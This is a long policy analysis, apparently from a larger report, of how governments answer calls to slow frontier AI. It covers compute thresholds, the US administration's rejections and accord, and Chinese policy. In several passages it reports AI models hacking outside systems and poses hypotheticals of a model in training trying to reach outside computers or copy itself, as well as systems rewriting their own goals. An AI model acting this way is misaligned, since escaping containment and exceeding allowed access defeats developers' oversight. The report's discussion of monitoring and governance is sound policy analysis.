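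A compute threshold also spares small companies, because a firm that can't afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to hire a lawyer to find out whether its model is dangerous. In SB 53's findings, legislators said they aimed not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that those companies' models may later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

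Critics of compute thresholds argue that the number of operations is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls Korea's compute thresholds blunt and favors oversight based on how systems perform.

Better algorithms are one reason for the complaint. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below the American and Korean thresholds. Pinsent Masons raised this issue about the EU's measure after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released strong models that it said it had trained cheaply.

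Newsom had used a related argument in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two decisions are consistent if a compute threshold is good enough for deciding who must publish a safety report but not for deciding anything more.

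Developers once used nearly all their training compute on one long initial run over text. They now use more of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. A law that counted only the initial run would miss this compute, so California and New York also count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company that uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the initial run and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold in both states.

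A developer can also train a small model on a large one's output, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's first version covered these small models if the compute to make them cost more than $5 million. The replacement doesn't mention distillation.

Compute used after training is harder to deal with. Many recent models perform better when they work longer on a problem before answering, and a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The same model can therefore be safe enough when run with little compute and dangerous when run with a lot, even though its training compute hasn't changed. None of the five laws counts this later compute towards its threshold. The first version of New York's law required developers to test whether running the model with more computing resources would increase the risk of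 critical harm. That requirement is missing from the replacement too.

Defenders of the thresholds reply that legislators have made them adjustable. The Commission must amend the EU number when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. It can do this by delegated act, without a new law. It had not used the power by September 2026, when the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had 10²⁵. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's office will recommend changes in annual reports from 2028. South Korea's number is in the decree, which the government can amend without going back to parliament.

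Which way to revise a threshold depends on its purpose. The Commission has explained that it wants its threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, which implies raising it as training runs grow. California's instruction to keep its definition on models "at the frontier" also implies an increase. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. A threshold that rises with the industry will always cover a few leading companies, and it will gradually release models that once seemed alarming enough to regulate.

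The defenders' better reply is that errors in a threshold are tolerable. If it covers a harmless model, the developer writes some unnecessary documents, and in the EU it can argue for an exemption. If it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can still designate that model. Errors in a cap are harder to tolerate, because a cap that is too low stops useful work and one that is too high permits the model its authors feared. Amodei's preference for limits on capability reflects this problem. Such limits, however, depend on tests that reliably measure dangerous abilities, and a developer can run those tests only once there is something to test.

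### Chip export controls

The United States does limit other countries' access to computing power. Since October 2022 its Commerce Department has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and successive administrations have tightened and loosened the terms. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

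An export control limits how many chips a country can buy, whereas a compute cap limits how many operations a developer may use to train one model. If controls left the company in the example with 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, its run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 11 months instead of 33 days. The company could still lawfully finish the run, and could shorten it by buying domestic chips or renting capacity abroad.

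More importantly, export controls restrict China without its consent, while American companies can train models of any size. A shared cap would hold both countries to the same limit, and each would need a way to check the other. Export controls can delay Chinese developers, but they can't slow the frontier if American companies are advancing it. Their purpose is to keep an American lead, which is an argument for training more at home. The same tools might help enforce a shared cap, since licensing records show where large numbers of chips have gone, but only after the two governments had agreed on one.

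### Whether any government has proposed a cap

None of the five laws caps training compute, and neither does Executive Order 14409 as the Congressional Research Service describes it. The administration made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, but that decision applied to finished products. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a cap, but its sponsors are legislators, so it isn't an official government position. The EU, Britain and the other governments that answered the 2023 appeals didn't propose a cap in their official replies either.

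This evidence comes from adopted laws and orders and from the public replies to the appeals. It doesn't include a systematic search of ministers' speeches, draft bills or negotiating papers worldwide, so it can't rule out that a government has suggested a binding cap in one of those.

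## The United States: winning the race and rejecting a slowdown

Since January 2025 the US government has answered requests to slow frontier AI mainly by arguing that the country that leads in AI will set the terms for everyone else, and that it must not be China. President Trump rejects both pausing AI development and pacing it. None of the orders he has signed requires a company to slow or stop a training run. Instead, six companies signed a pledge with him in September 2026 to police their own models.

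### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration regulated AI but did not try to pause it. It imposed the reporting duties in its 2023 order, and by July 2024 it had collected voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies, according to the White House (2024). The White House presented the order as a way to keep America ahead of other countries both in benefiting from AI and in limiting its dangers. Both administrations have therefore wanted an American lead, but they differ over whether developers must report anything to the government while building that lead.

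Within days of revoking that order in January 2025, Trump signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told his agencies to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its introduction compares AI to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, more American infrastructure such as data centres, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the government would use export controls, intellectual property protection and security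 screening against foreign adversaries.

The plan is a set of instructions to the government. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector, so a developer that ignored it would break no law. Lawyers writing for Mondaq expected the administration to use every tool it had to keep government from slowing AI down. They doubted that the administration could free developers from state laws, and they noted that the plan supports better methods of evaluating AI systems.

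In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws such as California's in court and asked David Sacks, then his AI adviser, to prepare a single federal law to replace them, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. California's SB 53 still took effect the following month.

### No central control from the UN

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The sovereignty argument for this view is that an international regulator would answer to governments with very different ideas about speech, surveillance and private business, and that American voters could not remove it.

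The statement was aimed at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body that China was promoting. President Xi Jinping pressed for it that autumn at the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. The Reuters report *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), carried by Newsmax, contrasted his campaign with the American refusal to let international bodies regulate AI.

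A worldwide pause would require checking that every country complied. If Washington won't accept an international body to do this, the remaining options are a treaty under which states inspect each other or a direct agreement with Beijing. Kratsios's statement does not rule out either, and the administration has since opened talks with China on AI risk.

### A voluntary review for new models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, took a small step back towards federal oversight with its voluntary 30-day review of new models. Biden's order had imposed compulsory reporting duties, so PPC Land (2026) overstates the likeness when it calls the path from that order to Trump's "a full circle, completed in 17 months".

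The order also addresses a narrower range of dangers. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's aims as hardening computer systems against "external threats", protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries, and developing the country's own AI capabilities. The threats there are hackers and foreign spies, while the pause letter's signatories worried about systems that escape their developers' control.

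Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, and Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", according to Fortune (2026). Later in June the administration made Anthropic suspend two models for about two weeks. It used export-control law because the United States had no AI safety law that it could use.

### Trump's answer to Amodei

After Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, Trump replied in several posts and remarks. He told reporters on a trip to Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the fear of AI taking over the world "a hoax". He wrote on Truth Social that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president.

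Trump's central argument is that "whoever wins AI, wins." On this view, if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, any danger in the next generation of models would still arrive, but from laboratories that American officials can't inspect, and China would gain any economic and military advantage from those models. Trump made a similar point about data centres in an interview with Time magazine: "If we don't build them, they'll be built someplace else."

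This is a good argument against a halt that binds only American companies, and Amodei makes a similar one. It is much weaker against a halt that binds both countries and lets each check the other's compliance. Amodei's third step and the employees' appeal in July were both attempts to make such a halt possible, but Trump didn't discuss one in his reported replies in September. His confidence in the American lead also weakens the argument, because the further ahead the country is, the less it would lose from a short delay.

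Others who oppose a slowdown argue that new rules would protect the largest companies. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, OpenAI could pay, but a start-up might not survive. On 13 September, Sacks wrote that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to shut out its rivals. Sacks had left his government post by then, so this was not an official position. But Vice-President JD Vance had made the same point for the government in Paris in February 2025, when he asked whether safety rules that large incumbents request would benefit the public or the incumbents.

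Trump's own version contradicts this one. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A given rule could ruin the leading companies or entrench them, but it is unlikely to do both. Entrenchment is the more plausible worry, though how plausible depends on the rule. For example, the compute thresholds in American state laws exempt small developers, and a waiting period between generations of models would mostly delay the leading companies.

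Sacks also argued that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without a law, and he told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that slowing down would be in a company's own interest, since it would face huge liability claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. There is some evidence that companies can hold back without a law. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners before any federal rule required it to, and it later delayed the main training of its next model.

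But a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue, as the employees pointed out in July. The companies also cannot easily agree to stop together. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei asked for government help partly because of this legal risk, so telling him that he needs no permission leaves part of his request unanswered.

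Trump thinks existing law is enough. "I have a guardrail," he told Time on 28 September, naming the Justice Department. He said he could use prosecutors and the FBI against companies that did bad things without destroying a profitable industry, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). This approach has an advantage over licensing because it punishes companies that cause harm and leaves the rest alone.

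But prosecutors usually act after the harm, too late to prevent the disasters that Amodei fears. They would also have trouble proving criminal intent if an AI agent broke into a system that nobody had told it to attack. And Trump has ordered the department he calls his guardrail to challenge state AI laws in court. The June suspension is better evidence for Trump's view, since officials found an existing power and used it quickly. But the power seems poorly suited to this use, because export-control law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, not to make it safe at home.

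### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House and signed two relevant documents. One was the executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring, it binds the executive branch "to the maximum extent permitted by law", leaves earlier regulations unchanged and gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress. If Congress ever regulates "Super Intelligence", the definition could matter more than the name because it would determine which systems the law covered.

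The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled *A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities*. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although two weeks earlier its chief executive had indicated support for a slowdown.

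Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits a company to:

1. Run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend.) The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
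2. Give an internal team the power to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. Assign an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the system, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

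The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would carry out the controls even if no law required them.

The accord does not define a danger that requires a company to halt training, set a limit on capability or compute, or let an auditor or official intervene. Suppose a company's monitoring catches a model trying to reach computers outside its test environment halfway through a training run. The internal team must see that the company fixes the problem, the outside auditor may later judge whether the monitoring worked, and the board committee receives a report. Any of them could recommend stopping the run, and the board could order it, as it could before the accord. But the company can also patch the test environment and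 continue training the same day.

The accord is therefore not a conditional halt. Even the G7's voluntary 2023 principles included a sentence against developing systems that pose substantial risks, and the quoted text of the accord has no equivalent. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

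Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. No agency can enforce it. Regulators might be able to bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it, but the case would punish the false claim and would not restrict the training run. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks celebrated on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

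The best argument for the accord is that the four layers address a failure that had already happened. Basu noted that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from auditors can learn of such warnings without relying on the executives. But the committee can still ignore them, and neither the public nor the government has a right to see them.

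The accord adopts a weaker form of the first of Amodei's three steps. It provides for an outside auditor, but the company decides how much access the auditor gets, and none of it is compulsory. On his second step, the companies may now discuss common safety standards with the president's approval, but that approval doesn't protect them from antitrust suits, and the accord has no provision for limiting the pace of development.

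### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its purpose, as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

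The force can make recommendations, but Trump has not announced any power for it to regulate. It was given 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, drawing on press accounts of the force's charter, reports that members will consider whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. They must also study the consequences of excessive regulation. Sacks is among the outside participants.

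A legal duty to report incidents would be the first federal requirement on frontier developers since Trump revoked Biden's order. The government would learn about models that misbehave, but the reported charter does not mention a power to halt training.

Clayton speaks about AI quite differently from the president. At his confirmation hearing he called it a "game changer" and argued that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). In early October he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, and that the force would look at current law and what Congress might do. But he shares Trump's priority. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the newspaper, because falling behind would increase the dangers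 from adversaries, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reported.

The comparison with finance implies more than discussion. Banks discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve, which can also order them to hold more capital or stop a risky activity. If Clayton's force recommended a regulator with similar powers, the administration would be changing its position substantially. The accord would already cover most of a recommendation limited to discussion.

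### Guardrails at home, none from abroad

Three days after the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, Ross Douthat interviewed Trump for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* and asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump said the risks could be managed. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He was also willing to work with Democrats on safeguards.

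Trump then claimed that China has no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. China does have binding rules for AI services, and Douthat objected that its guardrails are those of a totalitarian state. According to Lautier, Trump replied that whatever Xi says there is law. When Douthat mentioned industry leaders who see a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, Trump answered that the risk was less real than people claim and that the Justice Department could manage it. He also said he had told the head of a large AI company, whom he didn't name, to get ready for prison.

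It's hard to tell how much this changes. "Guardrails" may just mean the prosecutors he described to Time in September, which would be nothing new. His willingness to work with Democrats is a change from September, when he argued that regulation would bankrupt the industry. The election probably encouraged it, since any federal law from January 2027 will need Democratic votes in Congress.

Eleven days after the broadcast, Trump told other governments at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and added that the United States would not allow it (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and warned that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI,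 Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

Taken literally, "anything to control" AI would include the domestic guardrails he had just said he didn't mind. He was more likely restating Kratsios's position at the UN that Americans will decide what rules apply to American companies. Foreign officials at the summit received no offer of a shared limit.

The administration does cooperate with other countries on AI supply and security. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and strengthening supply chains. Asianet Newsable's account of the declaration mentions no limit on training.

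### Deadlines for the accord

On 3 December members of the force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. CNA (2026) and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quote the White House statement. It gives dates for each part of the accord:

- By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. The companies will also announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor alignment in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity.
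- By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for their controls, and "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These are the accord's first dates, so outsiders can now notice if a company misses one. The commitments vary in strength. Hiring an auditor is a definite act, but a roadmap only announces later work, and there is no promise that the committee will meet in January. The auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. The quoted parts of the statement set no penalty for missing a date and don't mention slowing or stopping a model's development.

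### Binding and voluntary measures

Trump has used binding orders mainly to direct his own agencies. His measures for developers are voluntary, except for the June suspension, which applied to two finished models.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | Federal agencies | Ended the duty to report large runs |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody outside government | None |
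| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The Justice Department and other agencies | None directly, but it could lead courts to strike down state duties |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies; companies may volunteer models | None |
| Order on the term "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | The executive branch | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody in law; six companies promised to comply | Only what each company decides |
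| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Its members, who must report | None |
| Milestones for the accord, December 2026 | Nobody in law | None |

The United States is graded "rejects" on a pause, and that grade did not change between September and December. It gets the same grade on pacing by agreement, since Trump argued against Amodei's proposal and has offered nothing that would limit the rate of development. It is graded "declines" on a conditional halt. The accord leaves that decision to each company, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, but the signatories acknowledged that their controls might later become law. The United States is graded "backs in part" on outside evaluation of models.

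The grade on compute caps is "silent" because none of the statements described here mentions one. An administration that objects to "anything to control or stifle" AI would presumably reject a cap.

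## China: development first, with state control of risks

President Trump argues against slowing AI development partly because he expects China to continue, and the official Chinese statements described here don't make clear whether it would. Chinese leaders warn that people could lose control of AI, but they also insist that every country has a right to develop it and accuse the United States of using its lead to hold others back. Chinese officials decide which AI services may be released to the public, but they have published no limit on how capable a model may become.

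### Development as a right

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China objected to exclusive blocs and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries, and supported an international governance body within the United Nations framework. It also urged developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control, and proposed testing systems according to their level of risk. The part of the initiative closest to a call for restraint concerned military AI, where China called on every country to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" (quoted in *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*, a 2026 article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily).

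The equal-rights argument is easy to understand from the perspective of a country without a leading AI company. If all frontier work stopped tomorrow, American companies would keep their strong models, and most other countries would still have to pay for access to them. But an equal right to develop AI doesn't help decide what to do about a system that endangers everyone, including countries that had no part in building it.

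China followed the initiative with an action plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own, which compared AI to the space race. Xinhua's translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan's principles include "safe and controllable", and its safety measures include assessing risks, managing systems according to their level of risk, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. It doesn't set a ceiling on capability or compute.

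The same month, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), it had 29 founding members, and eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, most of them from Asia, Africa and Latin America. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders.

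The organisation's objectives include wider international cooperation, better access to AI technology, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These are the aims of a forum for sharing technology and agreeing on norms. Enforcing a pause would require an organisation with inspectors.

### Leaders' warnings about losing control

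Chinese leaders spoke more openly about loss of control in 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace.

In a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi urged that AI always remain under human control and asked other countries to oppose "overstretching" national security, as Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*. The second request was aimed at American restrictions on technology. The two requests are compatible if the danger comes from badly governed AI, but they conflict if keeping AI under control requires restricting who can have certain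 technology.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford University project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that the speech was Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" of AI specifically. At a meeting of the party leadership in January, he had applied the term to future technologies in general. Arcesati doubted that Xi shared the fears of Western safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broad meaning that included preserving human judgement and power.

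Xi called for new AI laws, technical systems for monitoring risk and mechanisms for responding to emergencies, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in the same collection. If monitoring detected a model in training trying to copy itself to outside computers, the emergency response could include stopping the run, but the reported measures don't specify that it would.

Xi also renewed China's support for open-source AI, which makes any later halt less effective. At about the time of the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, as Chen and Gu (2026) noted in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. If officials found a dangerous ability in an open model a month after its release, they could order the company to stop work on the next version but couldn't recall the copies already downloaded. Schaefer pointed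 out that the risks of open release grow as models become more powerful, and she expected stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

### Guo Jiakun's reply of 14 September

China responded to the industry's calls for pacing two days after Amodei's essay, at a regular press briefing by Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun. A reporter asked him about the calls by Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow AI development, and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

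Guo replied that AI is "a consequential technology for the well-being of all humanity", and that all parties should jointly promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder good global governance of AI and benefit nobody. The English wording is from *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), published by Xinhua, the state news agency.

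By "fear-mongering", Guo seems to have meant Amodei's description of China rather than warnings that AI itself is dangerous. In Global Times's English report of the same reply, he criticises people for "spreading threat narratives" and "provoking confrontation", which suits a complaint about Amodei's description better than one about safety warnings. This reading also fits better with the safety warnings Li and Xi had issued that summer. If Guo did mean warnings about AI itself, his position would be close to that of Trump, who called such fears a hoax on the same day.

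Beijing had reasons to see the essay as hostile. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of leading models, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In April, Guo had dismissed a similar American accusation as "utterly groundless" and demanded an end to "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

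On the day Amodei published his essay, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. In a recent article, the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks", according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

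When a reporter asked Guo directly about slowing down, he answered by recommending development. Mint described his remarks as criticism of the calls to slow down, but in the reported wording he neither argues that slower development would be wrong nor welcomes it. This report therefore grades the Chinese answer on pacing "declines" and the American answer "rejects".

### The Global Times editorial and the Hong Kong panel

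The state-run newspaper Global Times used harsher language in an editorial on 13 September, the day before Guo spoke, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Mint, the newspaper accused him of trying to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut the country out of AI governance.

The editors also argued that leaving China out of global innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". This argument supports including China in any agreement, including one to slow down. Chinese companies build some of the strongest models, and rules they had no part in making might not bind them.

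The newspaper's opinion doesn't commit the government, though some later reports confuse the two. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, wrote that the Foreign Ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American technological supremacy. But the supremacy charge appears in the editorial, not in the spokesman's reported words.

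Advisers and academics are the third kind of voice. At a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December, several of them discussed the latest essays by Amodei and Sam Altman. The South China Morning Post reported their remarks the next day, and Faisal and The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI* drew on its report.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that "hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another". But he would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. A law ordering a developer to stop work on such a system would be a conditional halt.

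Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, a restriction that begins only once a model has rewritten its goals would come too late, and a cautious regulator would have to act on earlier signs, before anyone could prove the danger. Gao's position would then be much closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggest.

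Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute on AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He recommended civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with innovation, and he wanted the law to require companies to report AI incidents. The comparison supports halts more strongly than he may have intended. A new aircraft can't carry passengers until regulators certify it, and in March 2019 China's aviation authority was among the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. But regulators still let Boeing design and test aircraft, so the comparison supports halting use more clearly than halting research.

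The Free Press Journal's headline refers to "Chinese leaders", but none of the three speaks for the state. Their remarks are useful evidence of what the government is hearing from its experts. Fudan University in Shanghai published another example in June, after Anthropic suggested that the leading laboratories might jointly slow down or pause. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before the suggestion and released two new models five days after it.

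The timing is a reason to question Anthropic's motives, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The analysts' practical objections are better:

- Satellites can see missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre and hide improvements to its algorithms.
- There was no independent body to confirm that a laboratory had stopped.
- Developers might produce several generations of models while governments negotiated.
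- Start-ups, universities and open-source groups would be outside any agreement among the leading companies.

The last objection is the weakest, since few start-ups or universities can afford a frontier training run. The first is serious, though inspectors can still count chips when they can't see the software.

### Registration and content rules

China regulates AI services more tightly than the US federal government does. Binding rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have applied to recommendation algorithms since 2022 and to deepfakes and generative AI since 2023. Under the generative AI rules, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The company must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the government.

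These rules give officials power over release. For example, if a chatbot answers questions about banned political topics during its assessment, the company can't offer it to the public until it has fixed the problem. If a registered service later breaks the rules, officials can order the company to suspend it.

Chinese regulators have much less control over training than over public release. The generative AI rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train the most powerful model in the world for internal use without registering it under these rules. The rules also prescribe further training as one remedy when a model produces illegal content.

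Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, concluded that China emphasises the safety of applications and puts only modest requirements on foundation models. She thinks officials paid less attention to the models while Chinese companies were well behind the frontier, and that this is changing as the companies approach it. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal.

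The regulator's concern with control is clearest in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024. The September 2025 edition added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. According to Mint, citing Bloomberg, the updated text warns that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to scale. It also stresses the need to monitor whether technological progress could exceed human expectations and people's ability to maintain control.

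The American employees who wrote to Washington in July 2026 had the same fear, but they wanted a way to slow down, while the reported passage asks for monitoring. The framework is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

### Whether officials could stop a model's development

One Chinese rule applies to research before release. Trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require universities, research institutes and companies to send certain kinds of research to an ethics committee. The committee monitors the projects it approves and can suspend or end them. The measures also require an expert review for developing algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

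A committee could use this power to stop the training of a large language model, so the measures are the closest thing in China's published rules to a conditional halt on development. But an organisation usually sets up its own committee, which might hesitate to end the organisation's most valuable project. The measures also set no compute or capability threshold, and no test for loss of control, that would oblige a committee to act.

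The Chinese government doesn't necessarily need a published rule to stop a company. In November 2020, authorities halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. They could presumably also order a developer to end a training run. The absence of a law is therefore weaker evidence that China couldn't stop a model than it would be in the United States, where a company could challenge such an order in court. But foreign governments would struggle to verify an informal order, and the Chinese government could quietly withdraw it.

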